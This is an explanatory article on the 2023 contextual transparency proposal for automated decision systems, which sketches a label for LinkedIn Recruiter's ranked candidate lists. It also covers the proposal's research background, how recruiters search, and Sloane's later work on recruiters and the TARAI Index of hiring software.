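# Contextual transparency for automated decision systems: the 2023 proposal by Mona Sloane and colleagues

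## Transparency, labels and hiring software before 2023

Contextual transparency is an approach to explaining software that makes decisions about people or informs the people who make them. It assumes that no single explanation can serve everybody, so designers should shape the information around a given profession, a given system and how the profession uses it. The sociologist Mona Sloane and four co-authors proposed it in March 2023 in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their paper, *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems* (Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2023), takes recruiters as its case and sketches a label for the ranked lists of candidates that products such as LinkedIn Recruiter return. Much of the work they drew on was older. Some researchers had spent years building labels for data and algorithms, and others had argued that transparency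 depends on who has to understand the system. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, one of the five co-authors, had contributed to both efforts.

### When software only informs the decision

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes or informs decisions about people. *Responsible Data Management*, a 2022 article by Stoyanovich and colleagues, lists four criteria: the system processes data about people, it helps make decisions that matter to their lives and livelihoods, it combines human and automated decision-making, and its designers want efficiency and, where applicable, more equal access to opportunity. A calculator does not qualify, because it comes with no context of use. New York City had already taken a similarly broad view when it set up a task force on the software its agencies use. Stoyanovich and Howe reported in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label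 for Data and Models* (2018) that the city's law covered algorithms that "make or assist in making decisions".

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, define automated decision-making more narrowly, as a process that reaches a decision with no human involvement. This definition covers a program that rejects a loan application by itself, but it excludes LinkedIn Recruiter, a product recruiters use to search the profiles of LinkedIn's members. Recruiter ranks the candidates, and then a person opens a profile, saves it to a hiring project or sends a message.

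The wide definition includes software that ranks candidates, because their order strongly affects who is chosen. Readers give most of their attention to the top of a list, and *Responsible Data Management* describes visibility as falling geometrically from there. Even when two candidates suit a job equally well, one must be placed above the other. The candidate in four-hundredth place may well miss out without anyone having looked at their application.

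### How recruiters search

Employers usually narrow a field of candidates in stages: they source people, screen them, interview some and select a few. Recruiter belongs mainly to the sourcing stage, where the traditional tool is Boolean search, a search that joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, describes it as a core skill for finding candidates and notes that the technique is decades old. A recruiter looking for someone to build data pipelines might type:

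`("data engineer" OR "ETL developer") AND Python NOT intern`

The quotation marks keep each job title together as a phrase. (ETL stands for "extract, transform, load", the routine work of moving data between systems.) OR accepts either title, AND also requires the word Python, and NOT excludes any profile that contains the word intern. Databases typically process AND before OR, as USC Libraries' *Search Operators* explains, so without the parentheses the string could return data engineers who have never used Python.

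A search like this, used as a plain filter, returns only exact matches. This makes it crude, since it leaves out a senior engineer who mentions having supervised an intern and a "data platform engineer" with all the right skills. But the recruiter can check any result against the string to see why it is there, and can fix the string when it goes wrong. Recruiters put skill and care into writing these strings. BCS IRSG's *Searching for talent*, a post for the British Computer Society's information retrieval specialists, ranks recruiters' queries among the most complex that any profession writes.

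A ranker is an ADS that returns people or items in order of estimated relevance. LinkedIn Recruiter filters members and then ranks them, as Ramanath, Inan and colleagues explained in *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018). At that time the system translated the recruiter's keywords into standard titles and skills, and used these as hard filters to select a few thousand people from more than 500 million members. A statistical model then scored them, and the recruiter saw the highest scorers first, up to 25 per page by default.

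The score estimates a candidate's value to the recruiter, which the engineers, all at LinkedIn, defined as the likelihood that the person would both fit the position and be willing to accept a message about it. They measured success mainly by the share of the top *k* candidates who received a message and replied positively. One way they trained a neural network was on pairs of candidates from the same search, one who had accepted a message and one who had not. If *d* is the score of the candidate who accepted minus the other's score, the training penalty is max(0, 1 − *d*), which is zero once the candidate who accepted leads by at least one point. Training adjusts the network to reduce that penalty over many such pairs.

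So when a recruiter searches for data engineers who know Python, the order of the results depends partly on how likely each person is to reply, even though the recruiter didn't enter that as a criterion. A busy recruiter may want this, but it is easy to mistake the order for a ranking of who is best qualified.

*Search by Ideal Candidates* (Gupta and Sinha, 2016) presented a LinkedIn tool that let recruiters enter examples of suitable people instead of a query. The tool generated a query from the examples and showed it to the recruiter, expressly for transparency, and the recruiter could then edit it. But the query explained only part of the ranking, which also drew on the example candidates, and the balance between the two shifted as the recruiter made changes.

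### Publishing, simplifying, explaining

"Transparency" covers several different activities. For example, a developer can release code, data or a written description of how a system works. The paper by Ramanath and colleagues is a fairly detailed description of this kind, but a recruiter could not work out from it why one candidate appears above another on the screen.

Developers can also build a model that people can follow, such as a short decision tree or a formula with one weight for each attribute. How easy a model is to understand depends as much on its size as on its type. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, observe that people will understand a tree of three or five nodes far better than one of a thousand. According to DataResponsibly's undated guide, *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, a neural network with only a few nodes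 may be easier to understand than a very long list of rules.

Whether simple models cost accuracy is a point of real disagreement. Felzmann and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off, while Bell and colleagues cite growing evidence that it is small or absent. LinkedIn's own figures favour the trade-off, at least for this product. In a three-week test in 2017 the company replaced logistic regression, a comparatively simple model, with a large collection of decision trees, and the share of top-five candidates who accepted a message rose by 7.5% in relative terms. Recruiter's key business metric was based on accepted messages, so the company had an obvious reason to prefer the trees. (Logistic regression over a great many attributes would not be easy reading for a recruiter either.)

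Other methods explain a single output after the model has produced it. SHAP, a widely used one, estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular score. These methods work on almost any model, but Bell and colleagues warn that the explanations are often approximations of what the model did. An accurate explanation can also be useless, as when a rejected loan applicant learns from SHAP that age counted most and can do nothing about it.

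Bell and colleagues define transparency as the degree to which a human can understand a system, and an explanation as a concrete instance of transparency, such as a chart of the data the system uses. Under this definition, it makes little sense to call a system transparent without saying to whom.

### Labels for data, models and rankings

Food labels offered a model for presenting such information. A shopper cannot test a tin of soup for salt, so the manufacturer prints the figure on the tin in a standard format. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the format to websites' privacy policies in 2009, and Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in 2020. In August 2016 Stoyanovich and the legal scholar Ellen Goodman proposed a "nutritional label" for rankers, a short standard display of what went into a ranking and how the ranker produced it. They made whoever produces the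 ranking responsible for disclosure. In the version carried by RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, they call the alternative "disclosure by verification", in which outsiders must test a product to learn what is in it.

The proposal became working software two years later. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, presented Ranking Facts, a web tool that takes a table of data and a scoring formula and generates a label for the resulting ranking. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum,

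score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is an attribute of the item and each *w* is the weight that the user gives it. A panel named Recipe displays the attributes and weights. Another, Ingredients, lists the attributes that turn out to be most closely associated with a high rank, and these need not be the same ones. Yang and colleagues ranked university computer science departments as an example, and their formula included the average score of a department's students on the GRE, an admissions test. The GRE appeared in the Recipe but had hardly any bearing on the result, since its median and range were much the same in the top ten as among all departments. Someone who read only the formula would have come away with the wrong idea.

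The remaining panels deal with the quality of the ranking. Stability indicates whether small changes in the data or the weights would reorder the list. In the example, the tool fitted a line to the scores and called the ranking unstable if the slope was 0.25 or less, because neighbours with nearly equal scores easily change places. Fairness reports three statistical tests of whether a chosen group does as well in the ranking as its share of the list would suggest. The tool could handle only two-way splits, in this case between large and small departments. Diversity compares the make-up of the top ten with that of the whole list, and in this case every department in the top ten was large.

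The label fits a lot of information into a small space, and the GRE finding is a good argument for the format. But Yang and colleagues offered the tool as a demonstration and reported no test of whether readers understood the label or whether it changed their decisions. Ranking Facts is also poorly suited to hiring software. *Fairness in Ranking*, a 2021 survey, points out that the tool is for rankings whose formula the user supplies. A recruiter on LinkedIn supplies a query to a formula that belongs to LinkedIn, and a large collection of decision trees has no short list of weights to print.

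Other researchers were meanwhile writing documentation for the datasets and models that developers use to build such systems. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records where the data came from, what they contain and why someone collected them. A model card accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. *Responsible Data Management* counts both as relatives of the nutritional label and criticizes much of this work for relying on labels that people fill in by hand and that each cover a single component, usually one dataset or one model. A model card for LinkedIn's ranker could help an auditor or an engineer, but it would be the same for every search, so a recruiter could not use it to learn what had happened in a particular one.

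Stoyanovich and Howe tried to define what distinguishes a nutritional label from ordinary technical documentation. A label should be short and clear, give people information they can act on, contain concrete facts and allow comparison between similar products. Comparison implies a common standard, as they acknowledged, but a common standard is hard to reconcile with the idea that different readers need different information. A uniform format makes food labels useful because shoppers all use them for roughly the same purpose, whereas a recruiter and a rejected candidate need a ranking explained for different purposes.

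### Transparency for whom

According to the 2016 proposal, a suitable explanation "depends on the target audience", and a person in the ranking would want to know what had decided their own place and how to improve it. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, however, described approaches to explainable AI as predominantly centred on the algorithm, although people always explain things to one another in some social setting.

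Felzmann and colleagues made the audience an explicit part of transparency. They objected to treating transparency as a transfer of information, since disclosure achieves little if the recipient cannot interpret the information or act on it. They also argued that disclosure does not reliably produce trust, citing experiments in South Korea and the Netherlands in which government transparency had mixed and partly negative effects. They proposed nine principles. Designers should plan for transparency from the start, treat it as part of the whole process and communicate with the audience in mind. Once the system is in use, its operators should explain what data it processes, what criteria it uses to make decisions and what risks it carries. The organisation should also open the system to inspection, respond to questions and report regularly.

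The third principle, audience focus, is the most relevant to recruiters. Under it, members of the public learn how the system works in general, people affected by a decision learn about their own case, and regulators get more technical material. These categories are broad, and a professional who works with the system every day fits into them only as one kind of "user". Felzmann and colleagues acknowledged that their framework was "not a methodology in the narrow sense" and hoped that developers and other practitioners would help to refine it.

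Bell and colleagues came closer to a procedure. They wrote for technologists who had to comply with new AI laws, which they thought set goals without specifying how to meet them. They argued that people usually invented an explanation technique and then looked for a use, and they proposed the reverse order. A designer first identifies the stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses the system, is subject to its decisions or oversees it. The designer then determines each stakeholder's goal, choosing among validity, trust, learning and support, recourse, fairness and privacy. After that, the designer defines the purpose, a specific question that the explanation has to answer, and finally chooses a technique.

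Bell and colleagues' running example was a system at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people as being at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors see the rating and the factors that, according to SHAP, raised or lowered it, and then decide what help to offer. The designers had thought about the counsellors but not about the unemployed, some of whom might want to contest a low rating that kept them from better support. They report that even for the counsellors, the SHAP explanations increased confidence in their decisions but made the decisions slightly worse.

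I think that result is the most instructive in this literature, because the designers had identified a stakeholder, a goal and a purpose, and picked a respectable technique.

Bell and colleagues recommended interviews, focus groups and direct collaboration to find out what users need from an explanation, but added that researchers had not agreed on how best to involve users.

Recruiting had the same problem, but more severely. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain, in *Searching for talent*, surveyed recruiters about how they search and noted that search researchers had largely overlooked the profession, although they had long studied patent lawyers and healthcare librarians. *An exploration of the information seeking behavior of recruiters* (2021) still found that most recruiting tools were not based on solid research into recruiters' practices, and quoted Russell-Rose and Chamberlain's view that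 the fault lay with "assumptions made by developers" and not with the algorithms. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain's survey covered how recruiters write and refine queries, not what they need to know about a ranker to use it well. At the end of 2022, there was no agreed method for working that out, for recruiters or for any other profession.

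## The 2023 paper: its argument, three principles and label for LinkedIn Recruiter

Sloane and colleagues proposed such a method in a nine-page article that appeared on 13 March 2023. HR Dive, a trade news site, quoted their complaint that there were "no systematic and scalable approaches for establishing ADS context". They considered this gap especially serious in business, where outsiders can rarely inspect software that may affect many people.

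Sloane and Stoyanovich worked at New York University's Center for Responsible AI, which Stoyanovich directed. Ian René Solano-Kamaiko was a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, and Jun Yuan and Aritra Dasgupta were at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. The article presents the prototype label, a typology of nutritional labels for ADS, and data from a study of recruiters that was still under way.

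### From impossibility to professions

The paper's central claim is that "universally perfect transparency is impossible to achieve". Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025) restate the reasoning in *Human Resource Management and AI*, arguing that people bring different practices and culturally situated knowledge to a system. An HR professional looking at a hiring recommendation may therefore need something very different from a doctor looking at a diagnosis.

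This is easy to accept, partly because "universally" and "perfect" set such a high standard. An explanation complete enough for an auditor would be far too long for a recruiter with two hundred profiles to review. But the conclusion that explanations should be designed for a profession requires two more premises, and both are open to dispute.

The proposal assumes that members of a profession need roughly the same information. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, had already argued against sorting people by role. They point out that a doctor and a patient could both count as "consumers" of a medical model but need different explanations, while almost everybody, from the developer to the person contesting a decision, wants to know whether a model is biased. Needs also change within a role as people get used to a system.

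Suresh and colleagues would instead describe what a person knows separately from what that person is trying to do. Knowledge can be formal theory, skill with tools or personal experience, and it can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from or the wider setting. This scheme would distinguish a recruiter who has hired data engineers for ten years from one who started last month and has to look up "ETL", though both have the same job title and use the same screen.

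Simpson and colleagues reply that the decisions a profession makes are very similar across organisations. If so, researchers can interview some recruiters and design for the rest. A recent case suggests the similarity doesn't always hold. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality that was considering a tool to interview job candidates by chat and score their answers. They listed the questions that people in five roles needed to answer, then compared three ways of fitting the tool into the hiring process.

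One of the recruiter's questions was whether a given candidate met the criteria. The recruiter could answer it if the tool only removed people who lacked mandatory requirements. If the tool's scores replaced the recruiter's own first assessment, the recruiter could only partly answer it. If the tool also cut off the list at a threshold, the recruiter could not answer it for anyone below the threshold. The process differed in each case, while the profession and the product stayed the same. The 2023 abstract mentions business processes and stakeholder groups alongside professions, so contextual transparency can accommodate this result, but a single label for all recruiters may be too coarse.

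The other premise is that a common minimum of information would help little. Brännström and colleagues found two recurring gaps. The supplier sent some candidates' answers to outsourced human scorers without disclosing which ones, and the municipality kept few records of its informal selection meetings. These gaps limited what people in all five roles could find out. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates the human scorers had handled, and the municipality introduced new logging routines.

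Although this is only one case, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment, it shows that one plain fact can help several audiences. A universal label can't be perfect, but that is no reason to give up a short one supplemented with information for each profession.

### The three principles

NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, a summary from the university's engineering school, describes three "contextual transparency principles", each with its own discipline.

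The first principle is social science for stakeholder specificity. Designers use surveys and interviews to find out which professionals rely on an ADS, how they use it and what they need to know about it to do their jobs better. This would naturally produce a list of information needs, stated in the terms of the job, before anyone has chosen an explanation technique.

The researchers found that recruiters using LinkedIn Recruiter typically double-check the results for accuracy rather than blindly trusting the rankings. They also often go back and change their keywords. Recruiters said the lack of transparency made it harder to recruit for diversity.

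LinkedIn's search logs support the part about keywords. Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues (2017) report from these logs, in *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example*, that even experienced recruiters often need many attempts to arrive at a good query. The logs do not record why, so it is useful to interview people as well.

The double-checking is harder to corroborate. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, write that recruiters place "considerable trust in LinkedIn's algorithms". But the survey they cite found only that over 71% of 1,200 respondents used LinkedIn for recruiting, and people can use a tool without trusting it. Even a recruiter who carefully checks the first page, and catches the unsuitable candidates there, still relies on the ranking for everyone further down and can miss suitable candidates on later pages.

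The complaint about diversity is the best argument for a label, because checking profiles does not solve the problem. A recruiter who sees very few women in the results cannot tell from the list whether few women match the search string or many match but the ranker has placed them low. The recruiter should loosen the search string in the first case and read further down the list in the second.

The second principle is engineering for ADS specificity. The designers establish what data go into the system, how it delivers its output, and what assumptions, mechanisms and technical constraints lie in between. From this, they set out what a label could truthfully display.

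LinkedIn's engineers had already published much of this, including the filtering and ranking stages that Ramanath and colleagues described. Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018) add in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* that the company ranked candidates in several passes, periodically retrained its models on recruiters' behaviour and updated its index in near real time as members' data changed. The same search string could therefore return a different list a month later. A label for a particular search has to draw on what the system did in that search, and a description written once will go out of date.

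Outsiders can do some of this work without LinkedIn's help. *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (2022) suggests learning about a closed ranker by changing its inputs and observing the output, either by hand or with systematic sampling to estimate how far each attribute moves a person up the list. Behzad and colleagues found LinkedIn difficult to study from outside. They judged a full Recruiter licence virtually impossible for independent auditors to get, so they used a cheaper version, Recruiter Lite, which restricted them to the account holder's extended network, 2,000 candidates a day and the first 1,000 results of any query. They based their description of the ranker on public documents, some several years old, and acknowledged that LinkedIn might have changed the ranker since.

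The third principle is design for transparency- and outcome-specificity. Designers ask what outcome the ADS should ideally deliver and how information about its process could help achieve it. Applying this principle produces the display itself. NYU Tandon's example of an outcome is a more diverse pool of candidates, with an explainable ranking model to help recruiters achieve it.

It is a demanding example. LinkedIn reported in 2019 that it already adjusted Recruiter's rankings by gender. Behzad and colleagues set out the rule. If a group makes up a share *p* of the candidates retrieved for a query, then *c*, the number of its members in the first *k* places, should satisfy

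⌊*pk*⌋ ≤ *c* ≤ ⌈*pk*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. If women are 30% of the retrieved candidates, the first 10 places should include 3 women and the first 25 should include 7 or 8.

Knowing about this rule would help a recruiter who wants a diverse pool, because the rule preserves the proportions among the people the search retrieved and does not account for those left out. If the wording of the search string has screened out most of the women, the adjusted ranking will reproduce that imbalance.

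The rule also does not guarantee what the recruiter sees. Behzad and colleagues collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries, mostly in early 2025, and found that minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks of many of the rankings. They had to infer gender from first names, and they warn that such disparities may be difficult or even impossible to remove entirely from the top of a list.

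A label that reported the racial make-up of the results would be even less reliable. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in its survey, so the figures would be based mostly on estimates.

The third principle also leaves open who chooses the outcome. LinkedIn measures Recruiter largely by positive replies, an employer may care most about filling the post quickly, and a recruiter may have instructions to widen the pool of candidates. Each would want a different fact at the top of the label.

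### Passive and active factors

The prototype label contains passive and active factors. Passive factors cover how the ADS works in general and the professional practice of recruiting. Active factors concern the Boolean string the recruiter has just entered, so they change whenever the string does.

The label would appear within the recruiter's usual workflow. Recruiters could use it to judge how well the ranked results match the intent of the search, then refine the search string. This placement makes sense given the interviews, which showed that recruiters already check results and rewrite strings. The label would add information to those steps. According to NYU Tandon, the approach could also help meet transparency requirements in New York City and the European Union.

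NYU Tandon's summary opens with the idea that LinkedIn Recruiter would work better if recruiters knew "exactly how" it produces its results. This goes further than the article, which describes perfect transparency as impossible, and the label could not give recruiters such exact knowledge.

### An invented search

The results below and the wording of the label are invented. A recruiter runs the data engineer search from the earlier example:

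`("data engineer" OR "ETL developer") AND Python NOT intern`

Of the top 20 results, 14 mention Python. A strict filter would have removed the other 6, so the example makes sense only if Recruiter's filter accepts skills the system has inferred as well as those members have listed.

Ha-Thuc and colleagues describe a model LinkedIn has used to make such inferences. It first scores members on skills for which there is direct evidence, then fills in missing scores based on which skills tend to occur together among members. It sets scores below a threshold to zero. LinkedIn used these estimates in its search-by-example tool. In the invented search, the system uses the same kind of estimate to determine who knows Python, and ranks the 6 on their related skills.

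| Part of the label | What it might display |
|---|---|
| Passive factors | Recruiter converts keywords into standard titles and skills. It may count a skill that a profile does not list if the person's other skills make it likely. It ranks people by estimated fit and by how likely they are to reply. A missing keyword does not always mean a missing skill, so read the profile before ruling anyone out. |
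| Active factors | You searched for Python. Of the top 20 people, 14 mention it and 6 do not. The 6 were ranked on related skills: 4 list pandas or Airflow, and 2 list Spark. |

The recruiter can use the active part to judge who is likely to know Python. Pandas is a Python library, and engineers write Airflow pipelines in Python, so those four people very probably know the language. Spark is weaker evidence, because engineers can also use it from other languages, such as Scala. Without the label, a recruiter who double-checked would still notice that Python was missing from six profiles, but might assume the search was faulty and discard all six.

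If the job really requires Python, the recruiter's first thought may be to exclude Spark. That would be a mistake, since plenty of Python programmers list Spark too. Repeating the word Python would achieve nothing either, as the system already believes that all 20 people know it. The recruiter needs a way to switch off the inference. Supposing Recruiter had an exact-match setting for skills, the recruiter could turn it on and search again:

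`("data engineer" OR "ETL developer") AND (Python OR pandas OR Airflow) NOT intern`

The 14 people who mention Python still qualify, and so do the 4 with pandas or Airflow. The 2 who list only Spark drop out, and others can take their places. A recruiter willing to train a good Spark engineer could keep the original search and contact all 20.

So the label is useful only if the product has a matching control. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, similarly argues that a product should make explicit the state of its filters, their source and the policy for overriding them, rather than hide them in an opaque score.

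According to the same review, explanations must be checked against the evidence because a plausible one can be wrong. For example, one of the six may have ranked high mainly because the model predicted a quick reply. "Ranked on related skills" would then be misleading, even though the skills are on that person's profile. The passive part mentions replies, but it can't show the recruiter how much they mattered for this candidate.

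Facts about the top 20 also don't cover any suitable people whom `NOT intern` removed. The recruiter would need a count of the people excluded, or a few examples, to correct that part of the search string.

The active part depends on the recruiter writing the search query. In October 2023, seven months after the article came out, Fortune (2023) reported that LinkedIn was revamping Recruiter with new AI tools to simplify the search for candidates. If software writes the query, the label has to display it before explaining its effect.

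### Interviews, diaries and A/B tests

Sloane and colleagues had evidence about how recruiters worked with the existing product, but the label was a prototype. NYU Tandon describes evaluating the label as a suggestion and reports no trial results. It was still unknown whether recruiters would understand the label, write better search strings because of it or assemble more diverse candidate pools.

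Sloane and colleagues suggested three methods. Researchers would interview recruiters about whether their use and perception of the ADS had changed. Participants would also keep diaries of their professional practice, in which they could record a revised search string or a second look at a rejected profile soon after it happened. The third method, "if possible", was A/B testing, in which a random half of recruiters would see the label.

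Interviews and diaries are good for learning how people use a label day to day, but both rely on people's own accounts. With SHAP explanations, Portugal's job counsellors felt more confident but made slightly worse decisions, so researchers relying on interviews alone could easily have judged the explanations a success.

An A/B test compares behaviour directly, but only LinkedIn could readily run one on the live product, and the company would have to decide what to measure. Geyik and colleagues explain that LinkedIn used positive replies to recruiters' messages because better measures, such as whether a candidate received and accepted a job offer, were delayed or unavailable. A label could fail by that measure even if it helped a recruiter find more suitable people, because those people might be slower to answer.

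None of the three methods directly tests whether recruiters read the label correctly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of questions for developers, including how they checked with recruiters that the degree of transparency was appropriate and how they verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly. A small experiment could test recruiters' understanding of the label without LinkedIn's cooperation. Researchers could give recruiters a list like the invented one, show the label to only some of them, and ask them all to identify the six people who do not mention Python, explain why those people are on the list and rewrite the search. The researchers would know the right answers, so they could count mistakes as well as ask for opinions.

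## Sloane's later research on recruiters and the TARAI Index, 2023 to 2025

Sloane kept interviewing recruiters after the label paper came out, and two years later she published an explanation of why AI search frustrates them. *Boolean Clashes* (Sloane, 2025), a three-page opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, is about professional discretion, the freedom to judge a case by one's own expertise. For recruiters, this mostly means deciding who counts as the right candidate. Sloane argues that AI-driven search takes away some of the discretion that plain Boolean search leaves them. Her account of Boolean search is about low-volume recruiting, where suitable people are scarce and hard to find.

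### What a recruiter learns from a keyword

Suppose a recruiter runs the data engineer search from the earlier example as a plain filter, then deletes `AND Python` and runs it again. The second list contains everybody on the first, plus some new people. If *A* is the rest of the string and *R*(*q*) is the set of profiles that match a string *q*, the new people are

*R*(*A*) − *R*(*A* AND Python),

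which is simply everyone who matches *A* and does not mention Python. The recruiter can look through them and see what the keyword was keeping out. After doing this with a few keywords, the recruiter can predict what the next change will do. Sloane considers this the kind of transparency that recruiters' decisions require, even though it comes without any written explanation.

AI-driven search returns whatever is statistically likely to suit the query, and the results also depend on things the recruiter cannot see, such as earlier searches. Sloane imagines a recruiter who enters "New York City" because the employer needs somebody based there for tax reasons. The system might put people from Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top. Hoboken is just across the river, so they could commute, but they would not meet the tax requirement. A few hours later, the same search might bring up people from the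 Hudson Valley.

The change between the two searches is the worse problem. A recruiter who always got results from Hoboken could learn that the system treats a city as a region and allow for that. But if the same search string can return different lists, a recruiter who edits a keyword can't tell whether the edit changed the results. To find out, the recruiter would have to run each version several times.

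Sloane's example is hypothetical, and she gives no figures for how often this happens. The recruiter could avoid the problem in a product with a strict location filter. Plain Boolean search also has problems with location, since a search for "New York City" misses anyone who wrote only "Brooklyn".

Recruiters made similar complaints in the interviews that Simpson and colleagues later analysed. A technical recruiter had found no AI tool that came close to "basic Boolean operators" for sourcing, and a staffing manager disliked LinkedIn Recruiter's AI because it limited the information they could find. A sales director at a staffing agency objected that rankings reward candidates who stuff their résumés with keywords. That may be true, but keyword stuffing should work at least as well against a Boolean filter.

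### Working around the system

Employers often require recruiters to use these systems, so those who mistrust the systems look for ways around them. According to Sloane, recruiters know that the system records what they do and that this affects later results. Some try to "confuse" it by entering a wide range of search strings, then save all the results in a spreadsheet and go through the candidates by hand. This lets them decide for themselves whom to consider, but it uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

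Recruiters may also infer a candidate's gender or race from their location or education, hoping to build a diverse pool. Sloane concedes that recruiters' use of these systems may "sustain, rather than curb" human bias. A guess based on someone's university can easily be wrong, and a recruiter who wanted to exclude a group could make the same guess.

Independent research gives this concession some support. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) studied 42 high-volume recruiters and found that they departed from AI recommendations and justified unsystematic ways of sourcing candidates. So the problem extends beyond the low-volume recruiting that Sloane describes.

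This complicates the case for the 2023 label, which its designers hoped would help recruiters build more diverse candidate pools. The active part of the label could handle the Hoboken problem quite well, for example by showing that 7 of the top 20 people live outside New York City and that the system had treated the city as a region. The recruiter would regain some control over the search, but the effect on diversity would depend on how the recruiter used that control. One recruiter might notice that a narrow job title was excluding many women and add alternatives. Another might find the label just as helpful for narrowing the search to the few universities where the employer has always hired.

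A trial of the label would therefore need to compare the candidates whom recruiters contacted with and without it.

Sloane recommends going beyond a label and holding AI accountable by examining working practices as well as software, because bias can enter anywhere in the network of people and machines that makes a hiring decision. For example, an auditor who tested only LinkedIn's ranking would miss any bias introduced through the recruiter's spreadsheet.

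### Building the TARAI Index

Sloane's next project was the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index, a public database of recruiting software products that her group at the University of Virginia launched on 6 November 2025. The Cavalier Daily (2025), the university's student newspaper, reported that the index resulted from nearly five years of research. Sloane led the project with Ellen Simpson, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group.

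Simpson and colleagues began the research by interviewing more than 100 recruiters, other HR practitioners and developers of HR software by video call between 2021 and 2025. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered the interviewees' work, the products they used and their views on recruiting. The researchers found the interviewees, who worked in the United States, Canada, Australia, India and England, through professional networks, direct requests and social media. They collected no demographic information beyond career stage and country, so it is hard to know how well the group represents the profession.

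The team listed the products that interviewees mentioned, then compiled a second list from the exhibitors at the Human Resources Technologies Conference, an annual event in Las Vegas, from 2021 to 2024. Screening the 1,069 exhibitors for products used in recruiting left 450. The final 113 were products that appeared on both lists, were mentioned by several interviewees or appeared at the conference more than once.

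The method is sensible for finding products that recruiters are likely to encounter, but it favours established vendors. A start-up that exhibited once and that no interviewee mentioned would not qualify, no matter how opaque its AI was.

Each entry has four main fields:

- **Functionality** covers what the product does, including whether its AI eliminates ineligible candidates, assesses their skills or ranks them.
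- **Claims** are what the vendor promises, such as less clerical work for recruiters.
- **Assumptions** are the unstated ideas about hiring, people or AI on which the product depends.
- **AI clarity** is a rating of how well the vendor explains what its AI is for and how it works.

HireVue, which sells interviewing and assessment software, claims that its product can validate the skills a particular job requires. Simpson and colleagues infer that this claim assumes assessments accurately predict job success, and they cite evidence that skill and personality tests do not always do so.

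Readers can mistake the assumptions for the vendor's words because the researchers write them. One recruiter who reviewed the database was annoyed by the statement "AI can produce more appealing written content than humans", and appreciated a note explaining that it was an assumption, not a claim from the vendor's website.

The database has a searchable list of products for recruiters, arranged by stage of hiring, and a dashboard for researchers to study patterns across products. The team took almost all the product information from vendors' websites, which are often the only source practitioners have. They searched the sites with Google and ChatGPT, checked the results against the cited text and entered the data by hand.

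### Rating and testing clarity

The clarity rating depends on whether the vendor has explained the AI's purpose and whether it has explained how the AI functions.

| Rating | What the researchers found on the vendor's website |
|---|---|
| Clear | An explanation of both purpose and function |
| Somewhat clear | Vague or conflicting information about purpose or function |
| Unclear | No explanation of either, or too little information to understand the AI |

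Products without AI get a separate label. Suppose a vendor writes that its AI ranks applicants so that recruiters can start with the most suitable. That explains the purpose, but to get the label "clear", the vendor would also need to explain how the ranking works, for example that the AI compares the skills in each résumé with those in the job description.

The rating covers only the explanation, so a vendor that clearly described a poor method would score higher than one with a careful method and a vague website. The researchers compared their findings and resolved discrepancies as a group, but they do not report how often they disagreed, which would be useful to know because the scale's middle category is so broad.

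The researchers tested three versions of the database in 2025. In January, 50 to 60 people at a university symposium reviewed a prototype that covered five products. Most were academics, students or local residents, so the researchers asked them to play a recruiter, an AI auditor or an HR professional who buys software. All three groups wanted more detail about what the products did.

In April and May, eight practitioners reviewed a version with thirty products. Four attended a joint session and the others met the researchers individually. They asked for less academic language and more freedom to explore. For the last version, the team paid five senior HR professionals to walk through the database and discuss how they would use it. Three earlier participants also gave further comments. These sessions were useful for improving the database, but they could not establish whether it leads anyone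 to buy better software.

### What vendors write about their AI

Simpson and colleagues found that vendors often described their AI less clearly than the rest of the product. Loxo, which makes applicant-tracking software, explained its automation with examples but attributed its AI ranking to "proprietary algorithms". Findem advertised "source and match AI" without making clear what it sourced or matched. Textio, whose software edits job descriptions and messages to candidates, promised "AI that doesn't suck", a description the researchers cite as only somewhat clear.

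Vendors also used "AI" for very different functions. An application form that rejects anyone without a required licence applies a fixed rule, so a rejected applicant can easily see why. It is much harder to work out why a ranker put one qualified person below another. If a vendor calls both functions AI, a buyer may not realise that the product ranks people. Many vendors also shared fuller documentation only after a demonstration or sales conversation. One recruiter called some products "vaporware", meaning that they had a landing page or flashy demo but little or no working software.

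Simpson and colleagues conclude that hiring software is opaque partly because of how companies choose to write about it. This usefully adds to the 2023 argument, because a vendor could fix much of the problem without changing its model or revealing trade secrets. But Simpson and colleagues support the conclusion with examples and do not report how many of the 113 products fell into each clarity category.

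### ADP and the shortlist problem

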